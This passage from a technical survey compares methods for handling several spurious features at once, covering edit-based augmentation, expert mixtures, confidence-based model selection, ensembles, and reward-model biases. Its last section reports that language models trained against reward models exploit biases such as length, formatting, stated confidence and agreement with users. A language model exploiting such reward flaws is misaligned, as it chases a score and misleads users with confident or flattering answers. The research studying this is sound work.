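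Generated edits do worse mainly because they often leave the bias feature in place. In tests on the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the kind of background, while at most 0.3% of edits damaged the bird or car. The results also depend on the features found in each run. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs.

In one run on CelebA, the audit dropped the edit for gender but kept edits for beards and for a sports stadium in the background, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. The other two runs kept no edits and returned the ordinary model.

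Alavi did not tune the other methods for each dataset, so they might have scored higher if he had. On the original Waterbirds, for instance, JTT scored 80.6%, below its published 86.7%.

### Edits that change the correct label

An edit can change the correct label without anyone noticing, for example by painting a landbird over a waterbird while the label stays "waterbird". Training on such images teaches the model to distrust the core feature. If the core feature is right with probability $p$ and a share $\delta$ of the edits reverse it, it is right in the edited data with probability

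$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\,\delta.$$

Its weight falls accordingly. If the weights of the uncovered bias features add up to $R$, the model gets every flip group right only while

$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

For the simulation with five bias features, this gives the following limits.

| Features covered, strongest first | Remaining bias weight | Tolerable share of bad edits |
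|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | none, some groups already fail |
| 1 | 3.5 | none, some groups already fail |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 24.3% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 39.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% |

A barely sufficient selection therefore leaves little margin for bad edits. Covering the three weaker features protects the model when some edits are bad, and changes no prediction when all of them are good.

A bad edit can do far more harm when the training data has no noise. Suppose the uncovered bias features always match the label, and one bad edit reverses the core feature. Only the bias features then fit every example, and the classifier with the largest margin can ignore the core feature. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. Strong enough regularisation, which penalises large weights, prevented this.

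Deep networks were less fragile, but bad edits still reduced their accuracy. When Alavi covered only the background in the two-feature Waterbirds data and made 5% of the edits bad by swapping in a bird of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Covering the watermark as well let the model tolerate more bad edits. The theory first predicted limits of 10% and 50% bad edits for these two cases, which were too high. After Alavi allowed for the unequal class sizes, the predictions were 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down. Because this adjustment came after the experiment, the match is weaker evidence than a correct advance prediction.

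PEEL's penalty for inconsistent predictions can lower accuracy further, because it also trains the model to treat the two birds alike. With both features covered and 10% of the edits bad, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

The way PEEL selects edits adds to the danger, because an edit that replaces the bird usually changes the model's scores a lot and so ranks high among the suspected bias features. In the Waterbirds experiment, this swap passed the score test and was removed only because all 50 edits in the audit were bad. Without the audit, PEEL's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

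Alavi also tried training a network to generate edits that changed the classifier's predictions, using the image model CLIP to validate them. On the cat and dog photographs, the network learned to cover most of the picture with a pattern. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that destroyed or replaced the animal, and 92% of the corresponding edits on Waterbirds. Searching harder for edits with a large effect mainly found edits that CLIP had wrongly accepted.

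### All twelve kinds of rewriting against a selection

Alavi's language inference experiment tests whether selection helps. A language model rewrote MNLI sentence pairs in 12 ways, such as raising or lowering word overlap, adding or removing negation, lengthening the hypothesis, and changing names or style. Alavi kept a rewrite only if a separate inference model still gave the original label a probability of at least 50%. Alavi then trained an ordinary BERT model for a further 12,000 steps, either on all 12 types of rewrite equally or on a selection of them.

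PEEL and the learned policy both selected from the same 12 families, with the learned policy favouring rewrites that changed the model's predictions. MD-PEEL generated its own kinds of rewrites from the model's mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent over three runs. Its last row, included for comparison, uses a bias model built for the features that HANS tests.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | HANS, non-entailment half |
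|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| All 12 families | 84.5 | 64.7 | 31.7 |
| MD-PEEL | 84.5 | 62.8 | 26.9 |
| PEEL | 84.5 | 62.4 | 27.3 |
| Learned policy | 84.8 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| Product of experts, known bias | 83.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 |

Using all 12 families scored 1.9 points higher than using MD-PEEL's selection, but three runs are too few to tell them apart (p = 0.15), and the result counts as a tie under the rule Alavi had set in advance. With two more runs, added afterwards using a shortened procedure, the difference was 2.4 points (p = 0.04). Part of PEEL's shortfall comes from its consistency penalty. When Alavi used the penalty with all 12 families, the score was 63.3%, only 0.9 points above PEEL's.

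The order changed with other main models. With DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, using all 12 families gave 79.3% on HANS, compared with 78.6% for PEEL and 79.7% for the learned policy. With a small Qwen language model, PEEL's selection was slightly ahead, at 69.5% to 68.7%. Selection therefore seems to have brought no clear benefit.

MD-PEEL's result is weak evidence of how well a *correct* selection would do, because it selected the wrong features. The bias hypotheses it confirmed were about style, such as "Complex or indirect phrasing", and none were about word overlap or negation. There was evidence of a negation bias in one run, where "no" occurred in 46% of the contradiction hypotheses the model was most confident about and in 4% of the difficult ones. But the language model mostly restated such findings as differences in style. When Alavi bypassed that step, the negation edits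 failed the audit because a second inference model rejected 8% to 12% of them.

MD-PEEL's candidate bias features did not include word overlap. The word counts could not detect it because they covered each sentence separately, and overlap is a relation between two sentences. The language model that read the pairs did not detect it either.

The full set of 12 rewrite families did not cover the HANS features well either. It included an instruction to raise overlap, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites paired complete overlap with non-entailment, the combination that HANS uses. On the hardest of the six kinds of HANS examples, the rewrites raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.5%. The product of experts, whose single bias model targeted the right feature, reached 38.7% but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points.

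### When to cover everything

Covering every feature on the list makes most sense when the edits are reliable and easy to make and no one knows which feature will mislead the model, because a selection can easily leave out one that matters. With eight planted bias features, covering the first four left worst-group accuracy at 0%, while covering all eight raised it to 68.6%.

That improvement came with a drop in accuracy on data like the training set, from 99.9% to 72.6%, because the animals themselves are hard to recognise in such small photographs. If the bias features stay reliable in the test data, covering nothing therefore gives accuracy 27 points higher. The edits can show which features the model uses and, with a good audit, which of those can be changed without changing the correct label, but they can't show how often those features will mislead the model in the test data.

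Selecting edits helps when the list contains harmful candidates. Applying random edits from the Waterbirds list, which included the bird swap, gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 98.2% for PEEL after its audit. In the language experiment, the validator had already filtered every rewrite, so selection had less to remove.

Trying to cover every possible bias is easier to justify with edits than with bias models. Randomising a background twice leaves it random, so overlapping edits do no extra harm. But two bias models for the same feature can reverse the bias, and any bias model can also remove part of the core feature. Using many bias models therefore requires either selecting among them or combining them with a fusion rule that prevents double counting.

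## Deciding at test time which features to trust

All the methods described so far fix the features that the main model may use during training. An alternative is to train several predictors that rely on different features, then choose among them or combine them once the test inputs arrive.

### A mixture of experts for unlisted bias features

Honda and colleagues assume that each input has one of several latent features $a$ that predict the label, and that nobody has listed these features. The probability of a label then splits into one term per feature:

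$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid a, x)\,p(a \mid x).$$

A *mixture of experts* has the same form. BERT turns the input into a vector. $K$ small classifiers, the *experts*, each use this vector to compute label probabilities $p^k(y \mid x)$, and a *router* uses it to compute weights $\pi_k(x)$ that add up to 1. The model's output is $\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,p^k(y \mid x)$.

Ordinary training does not force the experts to differ. The router may weight them equally on every input or always use the same few. A penalty discourages both. For a batch of $M$ examples, let $\Pi$ be the matrix whose columns are the router's weights for each example. An entry of $\Pi^\top\Pi$ is 1 if two examples go entirely to the same expert and 0 if they share no expert. The penalty is

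$$L_R = \frac{\lVert d_\ell(\Pi^\top \Pi - I)\rVert_F}{\lVert d_\ell(J - I)\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. The denominator keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. Some examples must share an expert when there are more examples than experts, so $d_\ell$ sets the $\ell$ largest entries in each row to zero. The full training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus $\lambda L_R$.

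The penalty separates the experts' inputs, but this does not guarantee that the experts use different features. Two experts could learn from different sentence pairs and still both rely on word overlap.

### Two rules for recombining the experts

On in-distribution data, the model uses the router's own weights. When the features may have shifted, Honda and colleagues replace those weights. For weights $\pi$ and a decision rule $\delta$ that picks a label, they define the risk as

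$$R(\pi, \delta) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,p^k(\delta(x) \mid x)\right].$$

*Uniform weighting* gives every expert the weight $1/K$ and picks the label with the highest average probability. This minimises the risk if all experts are equally good.

*Argmin weighting* minimises the highest risk that any choice of weights could produce. The sum is linear in the weights, so the worst weights put everything on the expert that gives the chosen label the lowest probability. The best label is therefore the one whose lowest probability is highest:

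$$y^* = \arg\max_y \min_k p^k(y \mid x).$$

Both rules calculate risk from the experts' own probabilities. They protect against relying on the wrong expert, but they can't help if every expert has learned the same bias feature.

### An example with three experts

The hypothesis "The senator did not thank the judge" contradicts its premise, but all its words also appear in the premise. Suppose experts 1 and 2 rely on word overlap and expert 3 relies on negation. The router gives the two overlap experts weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the negation expert a weight of 0.1.

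| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (overlap) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expert 2 (overlap) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expert 3 (negation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Router's weights | **0.71** | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Uniform weighting | **0.53** | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Argmin weighting (lowest probability) | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.15** |

Only argmin weighting gives the right answer, because it needs just one expert to rule out entailment. Uniform weighting fails because two of the three experts share a bias feature.

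The same property can produce odd answers. If expert 1 gave neutral 0.18 and contradiction 0.02, the lowest probabilities would be 0.05 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Argmin weighting would then choose neutral, even though no expert gives it more than 0.18. This would still count as correct on HANS, because HANS scoring merges neutral with contradiction.

### Results when tuning uses only in-distribution data

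Honda and colleagues trained on MNLI, Quora Question Pairs and FEVER. The out-of-distribution test for Quora is PAWS, which contains sentence pairs that share many words but may or may not mean the same thing. They also reran earlier methods without tuning them on out-of-distribution data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Confidence regularisation here uses a weak model instead of a bias model for a known feature, and Group DRO uses only the class labels as groups.

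| Method | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 | 55.2 | 91.5 | 36.7 | 86.7 | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Mixture, router's weights | 84.4 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 34.9 | 87.0 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| Mixture, uniform | 83.0 | 63.6 | 89.1 | 47.0 | 87.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| Mixture, argmin | 81.0 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 85.3 | 61.8 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.5 | 63.7 | 90.5 | 31.0 | 87.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
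| Just Train Twice | 80.7 | 57.3 | 89.4 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Environment inference | 83.9 | 61.5 | 91.1 | 31.0 | 86.8 | 56.2 | 63.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 34.6 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 67.9 |

Argmin weighting gains 12 points over ordinary BERT on HANS and 19 on PAWS, although the model had no prior information about overlap. It loses 3.4 points on MNLI and 7.7 on Quora. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4.6 points on HANS and 8.5 on PAWS. The 55.7% on PAWS is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

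Group DRO does about as well on FEVER when it corrects only for label frequencies. Claims labelled "not enough information" make up about 40% of the training data but are absent from the development and test data, so a method that compensates for this difference gains accuracy without addressing any bias feature.

Honda and colleagues tuned the mixture by choosing the number of experts and the penalty strength that gave the lowest sum of cross-entropy and $L_R$ on in-distribution data. For MNLI, this selected 10 experts and $\lambda = 0.5$. Accuracy on MNLI would not have helped them choose, because it stayed between 84.1% and 84.5% for every setting they tried. On HANS, argmin weighting scored 67.2% with the selected settings, 60.9% with five experts and 60.7% without the penalty. These differences are only one or two standard deviations, but they suggest that separating the experts matters.

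In-distribution data still can't show whether to use the router, uniform weighting or argmin weighting. The best choice can also depend on the main model. With DeBERTa-v3-large, replacing the router with uniform weighting lowered HANS accuracy from 66.3% to 60.8%, while argmin weighting raised it to 74.4%.

### Using the router to detect a shift

The penalty $L_R$ needs no labels, so one can compute it on test inputs. A high value means the router sends most of these inputs to the same experts.

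| Training dataset | Training data | In-distribution test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.633 (HANS) |
| Quora | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.329 (PAWS) |
| FEVER | 0.010 | 0.136 | 0.082 and 0.087 (Symmetric v1 and v2) |

For MNLI and Quora, it would be enough to use the router's weights while $L_R$ stays low and switch to argmin weighting when it rises. But for FEVER, $L_R$ is lower on the shifted data than on the in-distribution test data. Honda and colleagues suspect that their experts can't separate biases as local as a phrase in the claim, because they receive only BERT's final-layer features.

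They also acknowledge that they have no threshold for a dangerous shift. A high value shows that the inputs resemble one another, which could be harmless, for example if they all concern one topic. A batch that mixes ordinary and misleading inputs would also get only one value.

### Do the experts learn different features?

On HANS and PAWS, one or a few experts dominate the router's weights. On FEVER, the same expert dominates for claims containing "did not", "does not" and "to be", but no expert dominates for those containing "united states". This is some evidence that the router responds to bias features, but Honda and colleagues do not prove that the experts correspond to latent features.

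Recent work on mixtures gives reasons to doubt that experts divide features neatly among themselves. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) finds that experts with similar outputs can be hard to tell apart even when the data determine their combined distribution accurately. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that experts in sparse mixtures, which activate only some experts for each input, specialise in collections of unrelated features. One expert could then hold several bias features. Argmin weighting doesn't need a neat division, but it does need at least one expert that avoids the misleading feature and gives the wrong label a low probability.

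For MNLI, Honda and colleagues tested only on HANS, so their results don't show whether argmin weighting avoids the conflict that Liu and colleagues found between overlap and hypothesis clues.

### Choosing the most confident model

Separately trained models can take the place of experts. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose CosMoS, which starts from models with different strengths. On Waterbirds, for instance, ordinary training is more accurate than Just Train Twice for waterbirds on water (99.2% against 95.4%) but less accurate for waterbirds on land (76.8% against 87.6%).

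CosMoS tries to use each model where it does best:

1. Calibrate the models on held-out training data by temperature scaling, with settings that bring all of them to about the same calibration error as the worst one. This makes their confidence comparable.
2. Cluster the unlabelled test inputs by the models' scores, with about 50 inputs per cluster.
3. Give each cluster to the model with the highest average confidence on it. Confidence is the probability of the model's preferred label.

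The method assumes that the training and test data are different mixtures of the same groups. If $z$ is an input's group, then $p(y)$, $p(y \mid x, z)$ and $p(x \mid y, z)$ stay the same, and only the group frequencies $p(z)$ change. Clustering also assumes that inputs with similar scores tend to belong to the same group.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and MetaShift, a set of photographs in which the surroundings are correlated with the label. For each dataset, they built seven test sets in which between 0% and 100% of the examples came from groups that are common in training, and further test sets that each contained a single group. The table gives regret, which here means how many percentage points a method falls short of the best available model on each single group, averaged over groups, so lower is better. LISA trains on interpolated examples. A dash means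 that the experiment did not include the method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.9 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 2.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | – |
| LISA | 5.9 | 6.0 | – | 3.2 |
| Average of the models' scores | 2.8 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| CosMoS without clustering | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| CosMoS | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as 2 to 5% lower average regret. On the three image datasets, average regret is 1.8, 4.5 and 1.4 points lower than with the best alternative. Accuracy averaged over all the test sets rises by only about 1 point. This may be partly because regret is measured on test sets that each contain one group, so every cluster comes from a single group. Mixed test data make clustering harder, and on MNLI clustering failed to bring inputs from the same group together.

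Almost all of CosMoS's benefit comes from clustering. Without it, CosMoS does no better on Waterbirds and MetaShift than averaging the models. This is expected with two models and two classes, because adding the models' log-odds gives the same label as following the more confident model.

CosMoS can also help tune training settings. Chen and colleagues gave it six Just Train Twice models trained with different settings. For each group in Waterbirds, the model that CosMoS chose most often was the most accurate of the six or close to it. Tuning this way uses unlabelled test inputs instead of labelled out-of-distribution validation data.

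### When the confident model is wrong

A bias feature can make a model confident in exactly the cases where the feature is misleading. Alavi's voting model shows when this causes CosMoS to fail. Suppose that the core feature is right 80% of the time in training, and that two models are perfectly calibrated on the training distribution. One model uses only the core feature, and the other also uses the bias features.

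When the core feature is right and the bias features are wrong, the first model gives the right label a probability of 0.80. In the second model, the core feature gives odds of 4 to 1 for the right label, but the bias features give larger odds against it.

| Bias features and their accuracy in training | Second model's probability for the wrong label | Model chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 90% | 0.69 | Core only | Right |
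| One, 95% | 0.83 | With bias features | Wrong |
| Two, 75% each | 0.69 | Core only | Right |
| Two, 85% each | 0.89 | With bias features | Wrong |

In general, the selection fails when the bias features together outweigh the core feature more than twice over:

$$\sum_j \lambda(\rho_j) > 2\lambda(p).$$

Below this limit, the conflict between features lowers the second model's confidence enough for CosMoS to switch to the first. Above it, CosMoS chooses the wrong model. Clustering doesn't help, because every input in the group has the same problem. Calibration on the training distribution doesn't help either, since both models are already calibrated this way.

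Several moderate bias features can therefore cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Chen and colleagues' datasets are less prone to this. Their Waterbirds model with ordinary training still correctly classifies about 76% of images with a misleading background, so the bird usually outweighs the background. On UrbanCars, a model with ordinary training correctly classifies only about 28% of images where both the background and the object mislead, and confident wrong answers are more likely.

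With two classes, argmin weighting has the same weakness. In the table's second row, the lowest probability any expert assigns is 0.20 for the wrong label and 0.17 for the right one, so the rule picks the wrong label. The expert whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 always determines the prediction, so on PAWS the pessimistic rule simply uses the most confident expert's prediction.

### One output layer for each known shift

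The *last-layer ensemble* avoids comparing confidence. Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, designed it for bias features whose number and types are known, but it needs no labels showing which images contain them.

1. For each bias feature, choose an augmentation that changes it, such as altering the texture or adding a watermark.
2. Train one output layer on images with each augmentation and another on unaltered images. All the layers share one feature extractor.
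3. Train a detector, also a single layer, to recognise which augmentation an image has had.
4. At test time, weight the output layers' scores by the detector's probabilities.

If the feature extractor is still being trained, the detector's gradient does not reach it, because that gradient would make it encode the bias features more strongly.

Li and colleagues use separate layers because one augmentation can undermine another. For example, altering an image's texture makes a watermark stand out more. On UrbanCars, the ensemble reaches 96.7% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training. The background gap shrinks from 15.3 to 2.1 points, the object gap from 11.2 to 2.7, and the combined gap from 69.2 to 5.9. No other method that trains without labels for the bias features comes close on all three gaps.

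The next table gives results on ImageNet. The first column is ordinary accuracy in percent. The other columns give the change in accuracy, in points, when the named feature shifts, and values near zero are best. The carton column shows the increase on the carton class after adding a watermark.

| Method | Accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
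| Ordinary training | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| One layer trained on all augmentations | 76.0 | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| Several layers, plain average | 75.8 | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −4.8 |
| Several layers with detector | 76.3 | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

The detector matters most for watermarks. Without it, the layers trained without watermark augmentation have as much influence as the one trained with it, and the accuracy drop nearly triples. A single layer trained on all the augmentations does almost as well as the full method on watermarks across all classes. On artistic renditions of objects, another test of texture, the single layer does better, with a drop of 52.6 points compared with 54.9 for the full method.

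The method can only respond to shifts on its list. It has no output layer for an unlisted misleading feature, and its detector has never learned to recognise one. Alavi's experiment with eight planted features suggests that this could hurt performance. The detector also learns from artificial augmentations, which may look different from natural shifts. This matters less on UrbanCars, because the augmentation swaps backgrounds and objects much as the dataset's makers did.

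### Averaging models so that their errors cancel

Another approach is to use many bias features without trying to identify which ones are misleading. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that this can be safer than using a few, because the features are unlikely to mislead in the same direction.

Their example is a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. A model that uses shape and background scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it wrongly predicts a cow. A model that uses shape and fur scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it wrongly predicts a camel. Averaging the two sets of scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly ranks dog first.

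The argument for averaging depends on having at least three classes, so that models can favour different wrong labels. With two classes, two models that both favour the wrong label still favour it after averaging. Averaging therefore offers less protection on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, where every misleading feature favours the same wrong label.

Lin and colleagues analyse a three-class model in which each bias feature keeps its training relation with probability $1-p$ and otherwise points to a random class. Suppose that two models each use two core features and three bias features, with no features shared. A single model fails if all three of its bias features point to the same wrong class. The averaged model has four core features, so it usually fails only if at least five of its six bias features point to the same wrong class.

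Counting ties as half an error, the error rate for $p = 0.9$ is 13.5% for one model and 2.7% for the average. (Lin and colleagues' formula gives 8.1% for one model, apparently because it undercounts the ties.) More generally, if each model uses $n_v$ core features and $n_s$ bias features, accuracy is an increasing function of

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

and averaging two models with no features in common multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2}$. The votes for the right class add up in full, while the misleading votes partly cancel.

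Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, unlike the two-colour dataset used to test DebiAN. Each patch is a bias feature that always matches the label in training. They trained two networks that differed only in their initial weights. At $p = 0.7$, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging them gave 78.6%. At $p = 0.9$, they scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging them gave 29.3%, so averaging helped little when nearly all the bias features were uninformative. With a single bias feature, averaging gave almost no gain because both networks learned the same one.

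The models must also be about equally confident and not too different in quality. Lin and colleagues examined an existing method that averages the weights of CLIP with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across five altered versions of ImageNet, accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. The fine-tuned copy was badly overconfident. On one test set, its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%. Training it with softened labels and blended images reduced the overconfidence and raised the averaged model's accuracy to 64.9%. These results support the theory only indirectly, because the altered test sets do not isolate particular bias features.

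Averaging weights can also fail completely, as it did when Chen and colleagues averaged the weights of their separately trained models and got exactly 50% accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Averaging the models' outputs avoided this, but on CelebA its regret was 7.9 points, compared with 6.0 for LISA alone. A much weaker model can therefore make the average worse, as Lin and colleagues' theory predicts.

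### Learning when a feature is reliable

Instead of relying on confidence, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) learns from several training environments which changes in the inputs signal that a feature has become unreliable. It fits one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data, then measures each predictor's error in every environment. A selector learns to use a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, to predict which set works best. At test time, the selector needs only a batch of unlabelled inputs.

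Their running example has a numerical outcome $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$. The model receives $C_2$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, but not $C_1$. $X$ does not cause $Y$, but it carries information about the missing $C_1$. $C_1$, $C_2$ and the noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the training data have no shifts, the best predictor is $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$, with a mean squared error of 1.5. Using $C_2$ alone gives an error of 2. If extra noise with variance $v$ then affects $X$ at test time, the first predictor's error rises to $1.5 + 0.25v$, so dropping $X$ is better once $v$ exceeds 2. The extra noise can be detected without labels because it raises the variance of $X$ in the test batch. A fixed choice to keep or drop $X$ would lose accuracy whenever the reliability of $X$ didn't match that choice.

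Unlike CosMoS, this method can learn not to rely on a feature even when a predictor using it would be confident, but only if some training environments contain shifts that break the feature's relation to the outcome. Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary of the inputs is enough to choose the right features when two shifts look the same in the inputs but require different features. The coloured digits described earlier pose a similar problem, since unlabelled images can't show whether colour or shape has stopped matching the label.

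In simulations and two applications, Zuo and Wang report lower errors than with any fixed choice of features, though the gains are small in one application, predicting income from census data. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) also adapts a trained model to unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that the core features keep the same distribution and the same relation to the label.

### What each method needs

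| Method | Test inputs needed at once | Bias features named in advance | Main further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with uniform or argmin weighting | One, or a batch to detect a shift | No | Experts that rely on different features |
| CosMoS | A batch | No | Models whose confidence falls when a feature misleads |
| Last-layer ensemble | One | Yes | A suitable augmentation for each feature |
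| Averaging | One | No | Models with different errors and similar confidence |
| Zuo and Wang's selector | A batch | No | Training environments in which some features fail |

A batch is easy to obtain when an organisation classifies a stored collection of documents, and harder when a system must answer each user immediately. A batch also works best when it comes from one source, because Zuo and Wang's selector makes one choice for the whole batch and CosMoS makes one for each cluster.

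The last-layer ensemble has the most direct evidence for cases where someone can name the bias features and alter them reliably. It is the only one of these methods with published results on UrbanCars. The methods that don't require anyone to name the bias features have not yet passed a comparable test.

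## Several biases at once in language models and their reward models

Most of the experiments so far used BERT-sized classifiers or image networks and tested them on fixed datasets. The closest work on large language models is on *reward models*, which developers use to train other language models.

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives the response a score $r(x,y)$. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

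$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The reward model is therefore a two-class classifier, and it learns bias features like other classifiers do. Three common bias features are length, formatting such as lists and bold type, and agreement with the user, often called sycophancy.

The frequency of a bias in the training pairs poorly predicts how strongly the reward model will learn it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on data in which the preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). Its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with response length. In another experiment, they planted a false preference for bold type in 0.7% of the training pairs and for lists in 1.4%.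 The reward model then preferred the bold version of a response 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time.

### Training changes the test data

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains a language model to produce responses that score well. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its original version $\pi_0$. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is

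$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that the reward model gives one extra point to responses that sound certain, and that 10% of responses sound certain before training. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of a certain-sounding response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the share to 45%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share rises to 86%.

In UrbanCars, the researchers set how often each bias feature would mislead the classifier. When a language model is trained against a reward model, that frequency depends partly on the reward model's errors. Training makes any feature that still earns reward more common, whether or not the responses have the quality it used to indicate. A feature's usual reliability is therefore a weaker reason to leave it uncorrected.

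Correcting one bias can also change how much training shifts the others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward that is the sum of three features, which can be called length, confidence and quality. Only quality has real value. In the original model's responses, the features follow a normal distribution, each has variance 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality, removing length from the reward changes the trained model's average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and its average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$.

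The table gives four cases with $\beta = 1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and only the language model differs. A test that scores a fixed set of responses therefore gives the same result in all four cases, even if the testers know each response's true quality. Telling the cases apart requires measuring quality and the other bias features in the trained language model's responses.

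In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the middle two cases, so confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues still class the harmful case as substitution, because their definition counts any change in another bias feature. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, gives a shift towards confidence, and the proof still holds. When length and confidence are uncorrelated, removing length does not change how much the language model exploits confidence.

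A negative correlation is plausible in practice. Language models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four training runs at each setting. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

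| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers dropped when the user objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed close to the original model's, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes in agreement with the user (last row) are not significant.

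The evidence that training pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this increase. A length penalty might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to confidence, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

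A correction can even fail on the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all responses, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But developers care about comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and there the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction also lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% when one of the reward models was used to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem in a set.

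Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with the measurements needed to show that it had removed a bias without changing others.

### Correcting several named biases

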